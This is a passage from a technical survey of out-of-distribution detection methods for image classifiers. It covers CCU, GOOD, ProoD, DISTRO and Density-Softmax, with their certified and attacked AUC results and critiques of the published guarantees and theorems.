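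These images lower the AUC that CCU can guarantee for separating noise from legitimate inputs. If the attack could push every noise image to exactly 11% confidence, those 5.29% would rank below the noise, and the AUC would be 94.71%. The attack did not achieve this, and the measured AUC was 100%. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed value is lower than the 99.9% that Meinke and Hein report for ACET, although they write that it beats what every other method achieved in practice. Their claim is correct on CIFAR-100, where CCU's guaranteed AUC is 98.70% and ACET's measured AUC is 95.8%.

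### Photographs of other things

All these certificates are for neighbourhoods of uniform noise. For more realistic inputs, Meinke and Hein report only the ordinary AUC, without searching for the worst case. The table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet pictures exclude classes that also occur in the training data, and the smoothed noise comes from shuffling the pixels of test images and blurring the result.

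| OOD images | CIFAR-10: plain | Outlier exposure | CCU | CIFAR-100: plain | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR set | 87.3% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 78.6% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet | 87.5% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 81.4% |
| Classrooms | 91.9% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| House numbers | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| Smoothed noise | 96.5% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 94.6% |
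| Uniform noise | 96.8% | 98.8% | 100% | 93.3% | 99.1% | 100% |

When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 images, CCU has an AUC of 94.2%, much better than a plain network's but slightly worse than outlier exposure's. That AUC means that in about one in 17 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar photograph, CCU is more confident on the unfamiliar one. CCU and outlier exposure train on the same Tiny Images, so this training explains the improvement over the plain network, and the Gaussian mixtures add no visible benefit. When a digit classifier is tested on letters of the alphabet, CCU's AUC is lower, at 92.0%, compared with 95.8% for outlier exposure.

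The mixtures clearly help on uniform noise, which is far from the training data in whitened distance. A Gaussian blur one pixel wide reduces the finest stripes in an image, which whitened distance weights most heavily, to less than 2% of their strength. On blurred noise, CCU's advantage over outlier exposure disappears for the CIFAR-10 network but remains large for the CIFAR-100 network, so blurring alone does not determine whether the mixtures can detect that an image is unfamiliar.

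### Small changes to every pixel

Most researchers who study adversarial inputs let each pixel value change by at most some small number $r$ and look for the worst result, instead of using whitened or ordinary distance. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues examined what CCU can guarantee under this rule. Their paper mainly introduces GOOD, a method that trains a network to have provable limits of this kind.

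Such a limit follows from CCU's certificate if the whitened ball is large enough to contain all the permitted changes. With $d$ pixel values and $\Lambda$ for the largest eigenvalue of the inverse matrix $C^{-1}$, any permitted image $x'$ satisfies

$$\bigl\lVert C^{-1/2}(x'-x)\bigr\rVert\ \le\ \sqrt{\Lambda}\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\ \le\ \sqrt{d\,\Lambda}\;r$$

The first step assumes that all of the change lies in the direction where the training images vary least, and the second assumes that every pixel changes by the full $r$. These are the worst cases, so a certificate for radius $R=\sqrt{d\Lambda}\,r$ covers the whole cube.

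(The published text calls this number the largest eigenvalue of $C$ itself, which would make the inequality false. In the two-pixel example, that reading would limit the whitened length of the opposite changes to 0.05, when it is really 4.0.)

With the same assumed eigenvalues as before, $\Lambda$ is 20,000, and $r=0.01$ requires a radius of 78.4. A uniform brightening by 0.01 would need a radius of only 0.078, but the certificate must also cover the finest patterns. The required ball is longer in the direction of overall brightness than the box of valid images, so a ball meant to certify a tiny change includes every brightness from black to white.

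A ball of radius 78.4 around an unfamiliar photograph is too large for a useful limit on confidence. If the photograph is about 55 units from the average training image, the ball contains that average, where the density ratio is enormous. Noise should be easier, since the noise image in the earlier example had a certified radius of 297.6. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the real classifier's limits were vacuous even on uniform noise, where they were higher than the confidence on any test image. The trained mixtures must have been less favourable than the two Gaussians in the example. Bitterwolf and colleagues had also retrained CCU with another network and more aggressive changes to the training images, which altered $C$ and therefore the whitened distance.

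They attribute the failure on noise to the mismatch between the two distance measures, which the large spread of the eigenvalues and the factor $\sqrt d$ make worse. This explanation seems fair to CCU, whose certificates were not designed for cubes, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a guarantee against small changes to every pixel.

A vacuous limit does not show that the classifier is overconfident, so they also attacked the classifier. The next table gives CCU's AUC for CIFAR-10 on unmodified OOD images, then the AUC of three methods after a search within 0.01 per pixel of each OOD image for the image that gets the highest confidence. They left the CIFAR-10 images unchanged.

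| OOD images | CCU, no attack | CCU, attacked | Outlier exposure, attacked | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 93.0% | 23.3% | 11.0% | 74.5% |
| House numbers | 97.1% | 14.8% | 3.7% | 88.0% |
| Classrooms | 99.3% | 38.2% | 20.0% | 91.2% |
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% | 75.7% | 98.9% |

The guaranteed AUC was 0% in every row for all three methods. It is a lower limit on the true worst-case AUC. The attacked AUC is an upper limit, because an attack may miss inputs with even higher confidence. On CIFAR-100 images, CCU's true worst-case AUC is between 0% and 23.3%, which is much worse than guessing. On noise, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

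Other methods can narrow such gaps. Meinke and colleagues mention later work that used verification software to prove limits for ACET networks against small pixel changes, though those limits were significantly weaker than GOOD's.

### Covered, not covered and undecided

The guarantee covers images that differ strongly from the training images in fine detail. It matters for images that nobody has tested, since one can find the confidence on a single image by running the classifier. The guarantee is proven for uniform noise and for everything in the certified balls around it. It should also cover the scaled and clipped noise that made plain ReLU networks almost certain of their predictions. With the eigenvalues assumed above, those images would be about 600 units from their own average.

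The same sensitivity can bring recognizable images under the guarantee. If the largest eigenvalue for MNIST were 5, turning a single corner pixel from black to white would move a digit by up to 447 units, while the threshold for a digit in the example with two Gaussians is about 38. CCU would keep the network's label for the digit but give it a confidence close to 10%. A seven with a white speck in the corner probably shouldn't count as unfamiliar.

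The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar photographs. In the case of the chimpanzee, Bitterwolf and colleagues found a version with slightly altered pixels on which CCU was overconfident. Entirely white or black images are probably not covered either. They contain no fine detail, so they lie close to the centre of the data by the whitened measure, where the network's own answer gets almost full weight. According to the dissertation *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers*, the method it describes gives guarantees only for data "very easy to distinguish" from the in-distribution and for very specific kinds of change.

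It is unclear whether the guarantee covers blurred noise or uniform noise with small changes to every pixel. The distance of blurred noise from the training data depends on how much fine detail the blur leaves, and neither paper reports certificates for it. For uniform noise with small changes, all the attacks on CCU failed, but the attempt to prove that no attack could succeed failed too. A certificate computed directly for the cube of allowed changes, without first enclosing it in a much larger ellipsoid, might provide that proof or show that it is impossible.

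## ProoD: a certified detector in place of the densities

CCU gave no useful limit on confidence, even for noise images, when every pixel could change slightly. Meinke and colleagues kept CCU's blend of a network's answer with a uniform guess but dropped both Gaussian mixtures. In their classifier, ProoD, a small neural network directly estimates how likely an input is to come from the in-distribution. Unlike CCU, ProoD gives limits on confidence around ordinary photographs, but it has no guarantee based on distance from the training data.

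### One probability instead of two densities

The small network, called the detector, outputs a single score $g(x)$, which can be any number. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}}$$

A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of −4 means 1.8%. The final classifier is

$$p(y\mid x)=p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)\,p(\text{in}\mid x)+\frac1K\bigl(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\bigr)$$

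If the detector were perfect, $e^{g(x)}$ would equal the density ratio divided by the prior odds $\lambda$, and this would be the CCU formula. The detector only has to learn that ratio, not the two densities.

Since $p_{\text{net}}$ cannot exceed 1,

$$\text{confidence}\ \le\ \frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,p(\text{in}\mid x)$$

With ten classes, a proof that $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ stays below 3% for every image near a given photograph would guarantee confidence below 12.7% on those images, whatever the main network outputs. The proof concerns only the detector, so the main network can have any architecture. In the experiments, the detector had five layers and took up 11 megabytes, less than a third of the main network's size.

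### Interval bound propagation

Meinke and colleagues use interval bound propagation to bound $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ over a whole set of images. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, layer by layer.

For example, a detector might have two pixel values as input, one hidden unit $h=\max(0,\,20x_1-30x_2+5)$, and the score $g=3-h$. At $x_1=0.4$ and $x_2=0.2$, $h$ is 7 and the score is −4. If each pixel can change by up to 0.01, $h$ is smallest when $x_1$, which has a positive weight, is lowest and $x_2$, which has a negative weight, is highest. This gives $h=20\times0.39-30\times0.21+5=6.5$. Since $h$ is subtracted in the score, the highest possible score is $3-6.5=-3.5$. So $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is at most 2.9%, and with ten classes confidence is at most 12.6%.

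These limits are exact for a single unit but can be loose with more units, because the method treats each unit's interval as independent of the others. If two units both equal $x_1$, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.02 to 0.02. This looseness builds up with depth, which is why these networks are shallow.

Bitterwolf and colleagues had already applied the technique to the classifier itself in GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). GOOD requires a limit on the logit difference for every pair of classes, which means 100 limits for ten classes and a million for a thousand. Training lowers the largest of these limits on unrelated images.

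This worked very well for house numbers. The network classified 96.3% of them correctly, and its guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 photographs was 97.3% for pixel changes of up to 0.03. A digit classifier trained the same way had a mean confidence of 27.1% on letters, compared with 87.9% for one trained with outlier exposure.

CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because the unrelated training images included pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. Forcing low confidence around all of them also lowered confidence on legitimate images. The ordinary AUC against CIFAR-100 fell to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for the plain network. Applying the worst-case loss only to the easiest 80% of each batch raised it to 85.6%, with a guaranteed AUC of 42.3%. Accuracy was 90.1%, about five percentage points below that of a standard network with a better architecture. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD's training method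 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### Training in two stages

ProoD avoids this conflict by training the detector and the main network separately. The detector comes first. With $N$ legitimate images $x_i$ and $M$ unrelated images $z_j$, training minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-g(x_i)}\bigr)+\frac1M\sum_j\log\bigl(1+e^{\bar g(z_j)}\bigr)$$

where $\bar g(z_j)$ is the upper limit on the score when every pixel of $z_j$ may change by up to 0.01. Legitimate images enter with their ordinary score, so the detector learns to resist changes only to unrelated ones. The permitted change starts at zero and grows to 0.01 over the first 300 of 1,000 passes through the CIFAR training data.

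The detector then stays fixed while the main network trains with the outlier exposure objective, applied to the blended probabilities. One could also attach a detector to an already trained classifier, but the guarantee would be weaker. For a classifier of nine kinds of animals, the guaranteed AUC against photographs of flowers was 50.1% when the main network was trained separately and 57.5% when it was trained using the blended probabilities.

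Between the two stages, Meinke and colleagues add a constant $\Delta$, called a bias shift, to the score. Like CCU with $\lambda=1$, the detector is trained as if unrelated inputs were as common as legitimate ones, so $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ tends to be low even for legitimate images. Adding $\Delta$ multiplies the odds that an input is in-distribution by $e^\Delta$. A shift of 3 corresponds to expecting one unrelated input for every 20 legitimate ones.

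The shift also weakens every certificate. In the two-pixel example, it raises the highest possible score from −3.5 to −0.5 and the limit on confidence from 12.6% to 44.0%. If $\Delta$ were learned during training, it would become large, because that raises confidence on legitimate images, and the guarantees would disappear. Meinke and colleagues therefore tried whole-number values of $\Delta$ from 0 to 6. They kept those whose ordinary AUC beat outlier exposure on held-out images like the unrelated training images, then chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. This gave 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for the animals.

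### Why the score falls without limit

The detector is itself a ReLU network, so nothing so far prevents its score from rising as an input moves away from the data. The asymptotic guarantee comes from one extra constraint, that all weights in the detector's last layer are negative. (Training enforces this by writing each weight as $-e^{v}$ and adjusting $v$.)

Let $h(x)$ be the output of the last hidden layer, $w$ the vector of final weights and $b$ the final bias, so that $g(x)=\langle w,h(x)\rangle+b$. As with any ReLU network, the ray $\beta x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and there the hidden layer is an affine function of the input:

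$$h(\beta x)=\beta\,Ux+a$$

The matrix $U$ and the vector $a$ belong to that region. The last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, so no entry of $h(\beta x)$ is negative. If some entry of $Ux$ were negative, the corresponding entry of $h(\beta x)$ would be negative for large enough $\beta$. So every entry of $Ux$ is zero or positive.

Suppose at least one is positive. All entries of $w$ are negative, so $\langle w,Ux\rangle$ is negative, and the score

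$$g(\beta x)=\beta\,\langle w,Ux\rangle+\langle w,a\rangle+b$$

falls to minus infinity as $\beta$ grows. Then $p(\text{in}\mid\beta x)$ goes to zero and confidence goes to $1/K$, even if the main network approaches 100% confidence in the same direction.

### The directions that the proof leaves out

The proof fails when $Ux=0$. The last hidden layer then stops changing along the ray, and the score freezes at some value.

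A detector with one input, one hidden unit $h=\max(0,x)$ and the score $g=3-h$ shows how bad this can be. As $x$ increases from 0, the score falls, as it should. But for all negative $x$, $h=0$ and the score stays at 3, so $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ stays at 95.3%. With ten classes, if the main network's confidence approaches 100% as $x\to-\infty$, the combined confidence tends to 95.7%.

In this example, half of all directions are exceptions. ProoD's theorem doesn't limit how common its exceptions are, whereas the exceptions to the theorem about overconfident ReLU networks have zero volume once its assumption about identical rows holds. ProoD's exceptions can also be the worst possible places, because the score can reach its maximum there. The final weights are negative and the hidden values are not, so the score never exceeds $b$, and it equals $b$ exactly where every unit in the last hidden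 layer is off.

We can check whether the theorem covers a given direction $x$ by running the detector once on $x$ with all the biases in the hidden layers set to zero. The output of the last hidden layer is then $Ux$. (The biases change each layer's output by a bounded amount, which becomes negligible after dividing by $\beta$.) Meinke and colleagues report that the condition held in every case they checked.

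### From a limit to a distance

The theorem gives no distance, but one can derive a distance for each ray. Write $c=\langle w,a\rangle+b$ for the part of the score that does not depend on $\beta$. Since $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is never larger than $e^{g(x)}$, confidence is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ whenever $(K-1)\,e^{g}\le\varepsilon$. Once the ray is in its last region, this holds if

$$\beta\,\bigl|\langle w,Ux\rangle\bigr|\ \ge\ c+\ln\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon}$$

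For the one-unit detector in the positive direction, $c=3$ and the score falls by 1 per unit of distance. With ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the logarithm is 4.5, so confidence is at most 11% from $x=7.5$ onwards. A bias shift of 3 raises $c$ to 6 and moves that point out to 10.5. The limit of 10% stays the same, so this drawback of the shift does not appear in the theorem.

This distance depends on the direction, unlike CCU's threshold, which is the same for all inputs, because both the slope $|\langle w,Ux\rangle|$ and the point where the last region begins vary with the direction. Near an exceptional direction, the slope can be arbitrarily small and the distance arbitrarily large.

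If there are no exceptional directions, a single distance does exist. Let $s$ be the smallest slope over all inputs of length 1. It is positive, because the slope varies continuously with the direction and is never zero. The hidden biases can raise the score by only a limited amount, so for some constant $B$, $g(x)\le B-s\lVert x\rVert$ at every input. Confidence is then at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ whenever

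$$\lVert x\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{B+\ln\bigl((K-1)/\varepsilon\bigr)}{s}$$

A suitable $B$ follows from the weights and biases. Finding $s$ is hard because it requires minimizing over every direction in the input space, which has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR image. The guarantee needs a proven lower bound on $s$, but an ordinary search gives only an upper bound.

Subtracting a small multiple $\kappa$ of the sum of the absolute pixel values from the detector's score would remove the difficulty. This gives $g(x)\le b-\kappa\lVert x\rVert_1$, so the guarantee would hold in every direction beyond an explicit distance. But it would do little for images. With $b=6$ and the same settings as before, the sum has to reach $10.5/\kappa$ for the guarantee to apply, and it cannot exceed 3,072 for a valid CIFAR image. The guarantee therefore covers no images if $\kappa$ is below 0.0034, and only those that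 are almost entirely white if $\kappa$ is slightly above it.

### Following confidence outward

Meinke and colleagues tested how CIFAR-10 classifiers behave far from the data by starting at CIFAR-100 images and moving outward in random noise directions. They averaged confidence over 100 paths. Far away, confidence approached 100% even for networks that had low confidence on the original images. Only the confidence of ProoD and GOOD went to 10%.

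GOOD has no proof that its confidence is low far from the training data. In every distant region examined, all units in its last hidden layer were off, so its outputs were just the constant biases, which gave nearly equal class probabilities. If all units in the last hidden layer of ProoD's detector were off, the detector would give its highest score.

Random directions could easily miss a rare exception, so Meinke and colleagues also searched for one. They started from a random point at distance 100 from the origin and adjusted it for 20,000 steps to raise the detector's score while keeping the distance fixed. They then continued for 20,000 more steps at distance 1,000. Across 100 directions found this way, even the highest $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ fell to zero farther out. Easily found exceptions are therefore unlikely, but this kind of search can get stuck before it finds the highest score.

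In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) repeated the test by multiplying a valid image by ever larger numbers, with the same outcome for ProoD and GOOD. Valid images never lie that far out, so the ProoD guarantees that are useful for them are its ball certificates.

### Results on photographs

The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with OpenImages as the source of unrelated images. For the guaranteed and attacked AUCs, each pixel of the OOD images can change by up to 0.01. The GOOD network is the version that was trained with the worst-case loss on 80% of each batch.

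| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: AUC | Guaranteed | Attacked | House numbers: AUC | Guaranteed | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.01% | 90.0% | 0% | under 1% | 93.8% | 0% | under 1% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 91.1% | 0% | under 1% | 97.3% | 0% | under 1% |
| ACET | 93.43% | 86.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 99.3% | 0% | 4.6% |
| GOOD | 87.39% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 57.1% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 76.8% |
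| ProoD's detector alone | – | 62.9% | 57.1% | 57.8% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 66.4% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 46.8% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 54.1% |

ProoD matches the plain network's accuracy, and on unmodified images it performs close to or slightly better than outlier exposure. The detector alone is poor at recognizing unfamiliar photographs, but this hardly matters when the main network already gives them low confidence. If an attack makes the main network overconfident, the detector still limits ProoD's confidence.

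In the table, ProoD's guaranteed and attacked values differ by less than a percentage point, so a better proof could improve the guarantee only slightly. On CIFAR-100, the true worst case lies between 46.1% and 46.8%.

For uniform noise, however, the guaranteed AUC is only 35.0%, although attacks lowered the actual AUC only to 94.7%. ProoD's detector does not measure the whitened distance that made noise the best case for CCU. On its own, the detector barely separates noise from CIFAR-10 images, with an ordinary AUC of 53.8%.

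The guarantees are weaker with 100 classes. A CIFAR-100 network with 77.16% accuracy had a guaranteed AUC of 17.3% against CIFAR-10 images. The guarantees are stronger for the network that classifies nine kinds of animals in high-resolution photographs, at 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft. The CIFAR-10 network's detector was trained only for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, but its guarantee against CIFAR-100 was still 39.2% when the permitted change was about 0.03, down from 46.1% at 0.01.

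### What a guaranteed AUC of 46% means

The guaranteed AUC is calculated as if an attacker could raise the classifier's confidence on every OOD image but could not alter the in-distribution images, so a value below 50% does not mean that the classifier is worse than guessing.

For example, suppose a classifier gives four legitimate images confidences of 99%, 90%, 60% and 40%, and four OOD images 30% or less. The ordinary AUC is 100%. Now suppose the proved upper limits for the OOD images are 95%, 92%, 70% and 50%. The first legitimate image is above all four limits, the second above two, the third above one and the last above none. Seven of the 16 pairs are therefore guaranteed to stay in the right order, and the guaranteed AUC is 44%. A guaranteed AUC of 46.1% means that the legitimate image keeps the higher confidence in at least 46.1% of pairs, whatever an attacker does within the permitted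 range. For outlier exposure, an attack reduced that share to less than 1%.

The guaranteed AUC means little without the ordinary AUC, however. A classifier that gave every input a confidence of exactly $1/K$ could not be attacked, and the usual formula, which counts a tie as half a success, would give it a guaranteed AUC of 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out this flaw and propose counting ties as failures, which lowers that classifier's AUC to zero. ProoD's result is meaningful because the same classifier also has an ordinary AUC of 89.8%.

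ProoD does much worse when a system uses a threshold to reject inputs. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that the CIFAR-10 network accepts 95% of legitimate images. At that threshold, it accepts 48.0% of unmodified CIFAR-100 images and 9.1% of unmodified house numbers. Under attack, it accepts 99.7% and 100%, respectively. These attacks actually succeed, so the problem is more than a missing proof. The guarantee can help only at stricter thresholds, which reject more than 5% of legitimate images. The detector alone does better under attack, provably accepting at most 84.9% of house numbers, but it accepts 76.9% of unmodified ones, far more than ProoD.

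### Limits, retests and successors

Meinke and colleagues list the trivial guarantee at this threshold among ProoD's limits. They also note that ProoD needs a suitable collection of unrelated images for training, does not protect legitimate images from attack, and would need something other than interval bounds to handle other kinds of change to an image.

The last limit is a deliberate choice, since protecting legitimate images usually lowers accuracy. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, object to defences that make this choice, because an attacker could also make a system reject a legitimate image, such as a road sign. They attacked both legitimate and out-of-distribution images with changes of about 0.03 per pixel, and almost all the earlier defences they tested did worse than chance. They did not test ProoD.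 Their own method had an AUC of 69.3% for CIFAR-10 under this attack, but it has no proven guarantee.

A robustness figure without a proof can be badly wrong. The published ATOM paper reported nearly perfect results under attack for a classifier trained with an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Meinke and colleagues used stronger attacks and allowed smaller changes to the input, and they reduced the classifier's AUC for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers to 8.6%.

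Franco and colleagues retrained ProoD with only 50,000 unrelated images and reproduced the method's main result. For CIFAR-10, its guaranteed AUC averaged 63.4% over a range of OOD datasets, with an accuracy of 95.2%. Not all of their results are reliable, however. For ATOM they report a guaranteed AUC of 97.6% and an attacked AUC of 62.8%, which is impossible because the guaranteed AUC is a lower limit on the worst-case AUC and the attacked AUC is an upper limit.

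Their own system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's detector and puts a denoiser in front of the main network. The denoiser is a single step of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. On legitimate images attacked with changes of up to 0.008 per pixel, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 73.3%. The AUC for attacked OOD images rose from 64.2% to 83.2%, but the guaranteed AUC stayed at 59.5% because the detector was the same. Some of the apparent gain may come from weaker attacks, because the denoiser adds randomness, which Franco and colleagues acknowledge makes standard attacks much less effective.

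DISTRO also has a second guarantee, for changes of limited straight-line length, with a much higher guaranteed AUC of 89.0%, but this figure is not a true lower limit. The method can bound only confidences above 50%, and Franco and colleagues give every other image a score of zero. An OOD image with 40% confidence therefore counts as perfectly safe, although no one has proved how high an attack could raise its confidence.

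More recent methods are mostly designed to resist attacks, but without proofs that they do. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains against attacks on both legitimate and unrelated images and reports an average AUC under attack about seven percentage points above that of the next best method. Its main comparison covers four other training methods but not ProoD.

Meinke and colleagues also combined ProoD's detector with a CIFAR-10 network that resists attacks on legitimate images and has an accuracy of 87.35%. The attacked AUC against CIFAR-100 was 75.6%, compared with 46.8% for ordinary ProoD, but the guaranteed AUC was only 14.3%. The limits on confidence for OOD images depend only on the detector, so the guarantee must be lower because the robust network is less confident on legitimate images, and fewer of them exceed those limits.

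## Density models over learned features and text

ProoD dropped CCU's density models because Gaussian mixtures describe photographs poorly. Other researchers kept a density model but fitted it to features from a trained network instead of pixels. This detects unfamiliar photographs much better, but the proofs are weaker because they concern distances between features, which need not match distances between inputs.

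### Features in place of pixels

An input's features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, are fewer than its pixels. A Wide ResNet, common in these experiments, reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image to 640 features, and ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph to 2,048. Distances between features also reflect differences in meaning better than distances between pixel values do. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values, but a good classifier gives both versions similar features.

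In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) give both reasons for modelling features, but also note the drawback that features keep only what the task requires. A network that classifies shapes may discard colour, and then no density model fitted to its features can detect that an object has a strange colour.

### Density-Softmax

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, multiply a network's logits by a density. Let $z=f(x)$ be the features of an input, $g_k(z)$ the logit of class $k$, and $s(z)$ the density at $z$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is

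$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp\bigl(s(z)\,g_k(z)\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl(s(z)\,g_j(z)\bigr)}$$

Training has three steps and uses no unrelated images. Bui and Liu first train the whole network on the labelled images as usual, but add a small penalty proportional to $(\lVert\nabla f\rVert-1)^2$, where $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $f$ stretches a tiny change to the input. The penalty is meant to make $f$ *1-Lipschitz*, so that two inputs are never farther apart in features than in pixels. They then freeze $f$, fit a normalizing flow to the training features, and divide its density by the highest value it takes on any training image. Finally, they retrain the last layer with the multiplier in place.

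Multiplying the logits by $s$ is temperature scaling with a different temperature, $1/s$, for each input. The table shows the results for the cat, dog and horse logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the first section, and for logits ten times as large. The last column blends the probabilities from the larger logits with a uniform guess, as CCU does, using $s$ as the weight.

| Scaled density $s$ | Density-Softmax, logits 2, 1, 0 | Density-Softmax, logits 20, 10, 0 | Blend, logits 20, 10, 0 |
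|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 99.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 66.5% | 40.0% |
| 0.01 | 33.7% | 36.7% | 34.0% |

Unlike the probabilities in a blend, logits have no ceiling, so in Density-Softmax a large logit can partly cancel a low density.

Dividing by the highest training density can make the multiplier far too small when there are many dimensions. Suppose the 640 features followed a standard Gaussian. Among 50,000 training images, the one nearest the centre would have a density about $10^{30}$ times that of a typical image, so a typical image would get a multiplier near $10^{-30}$ and an almost uniform prediction. The trained classifiers don't behave like this, since they are well calibrated on ordinary test images. Bui and Liu's settings for the image datasets include a "scale range" that they don't explain in their algorithm, and it may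 prevent the problem.

### Results on altered photographs

Bui and Liu mostly tested calibration on images of the known classes. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and for a version with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. As before, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
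|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 76.1% | 0.153 |
| Ensemble of networks | 96.6% | 0.010 | 77.9% | 0.087 |
| Density-Softmax without the penalty | 96.1% | 0.015 | 77.0% | 0.086 |
| Density-Softmax | 96.0% | 0.010 | 79.2% | 0.060 |

The density and the retrained last layer account for most of the improvement in calibration on corrupted images, and the penalty adds the rest. The gain in accuracy must come from the penalty and the retraining, because a positive multiplier cannot change which class ranks highest. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the calibration error fell from 0.103 to 0.042. The flow adds about 80,000 parameters to a network of 36.5 million. The classifier is nearly as fast as a plain network, whereas the ensemble takes about three times as long.

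The gains are smaller for unfamiliar classes. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of separation, rose from 0.745 to 0.804 for CIFAR-10 images and from 0.882 to 0.910 for house numbers. The only test far from the training inputs used two-dimensional toy data, and the classifier's predictions became uniform there.

(Bui and Liu also built a version for predicting numbers, *Density-Regression* (2024), in which a low density widens the predicted range.)

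### Far away in feature space

Bui and Liu's main theorem is that predictions become uniform as the features move infinitely far from the training features. They argue that because the density goes to zero, every product $s(z)\,g_k(z)$ also goes to zero. This does not follow if the logits grow as fast as the density falls, and the logits do grow because the last layer is linear. For example, if the density fell like $1/\sqrt\rho$ at feature distance $\rho$ while the gap between two logits grew like $10\rho$, the product of the density and the gap would grow like $10\sqrt\rho$, and confidence would approach 100%.

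A Gaussian density falls fast enough. If no two logits differ by more than $G$, the largest probability is at most $e^{sG}/K$, so confidence is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ whenever

$$s(z)\,G(z)\le\ln(1+\varepsilon)$$

With $s=e^{-\rho^2/2}$, $G=10\rho$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this holds at every feature distance beyond 3.44. The repaired theorem therefore gives a distance guarantee, but only for distances in feature space.

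It also has to hold for the density model that Bui and Liu used. They rely on a lemma about Gaussian mixtures and radial flows, but their experiments use coupling flows. Each layer of a coupling flow leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. In Bui and Liu's design, the network for the scale ends in a function bounded between −1 and 1, and the shift can grow at most in proportion to its input. With the standard form of these layers, distant features therefore correspond to points proportionally far out in the Gaussian from which the flow starts, and the layers change volumes only by a bounded factor. The density must therefore fall at least as fast as some Gaussian, which is enough for the result to hold.

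It is harder to defend the theorem's further claim that the network's own prediction is preserved as the distance to the training features goes to zero. Bui and Liu define this distance as the average over all training features, which can reach zero only if those features all coincide. Even a new input with the same features as a training image gets a multiplier of 0.5 if that image has half the highest density.

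According to another theorem, uncertainty always increases with this average distance, but the proof assumes the density is a single one-dimensional Gaussian. A classifier's features usually form one cluster per class. Suppose three clusters of width 1 lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10. The middle of the triangle is 5.8 from each cluster, while a point inside one cluster is on average 6.7 from the training features. The middle is therefore closer to the training features on average, even though the density there is nearly six million times lower. Density-Softmax has low confidence in the middle, as it should, which contradicts the theorem.

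Bui and Liu also claim that the multiplier cannot worsen the calibration of a plain softmax that is overconfident at every level of confidence, but it can if it lowers confidence too far. If accuracy is 90% and confidence drops from 95% to 50%, the gap between accuracy and confidence grows from five percentage points to 40.

### From features back to inputs

Suppose the inputs are points in the plane, the training data lie near the origin, and the network's only feature is the first coordinate, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. This function is 1-Lipschitz. The point $(0,1000)$ is about a thousand units from the data but has the same feature value as the origin, so Density-Softmax assigns both the same confidence.

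A 1-Lipschitz network ensures that inputs with distant features are themselves distant. The guarantee needs the converse, that distant inputs have distant features. That requires a lower limit as well:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \le\ \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\ \le\ L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

with $L_1$ above zero. If confidence is low at every feature distance beyond $R$ from the training features, it is then also low at every input more than $R/L_1$ from the training inputs. Bui and Liu acknowledge that their guarantee holds in feature space only and that their penalty aims at the upper limit.

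The lower limit cannot hold for all pairs of inputs if there are fewer features than pixels. A continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 640 always gives some different inputs identical features. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore rules out this proof, although it makes densities easier to fit. An asymptotic guarantee only requires that the features go to infinity whenever the input does. Adding the sum of the absolute pixel values as an extra feature would achieve this, but, as with the similar repair to ProoD, it would do little for valid images.

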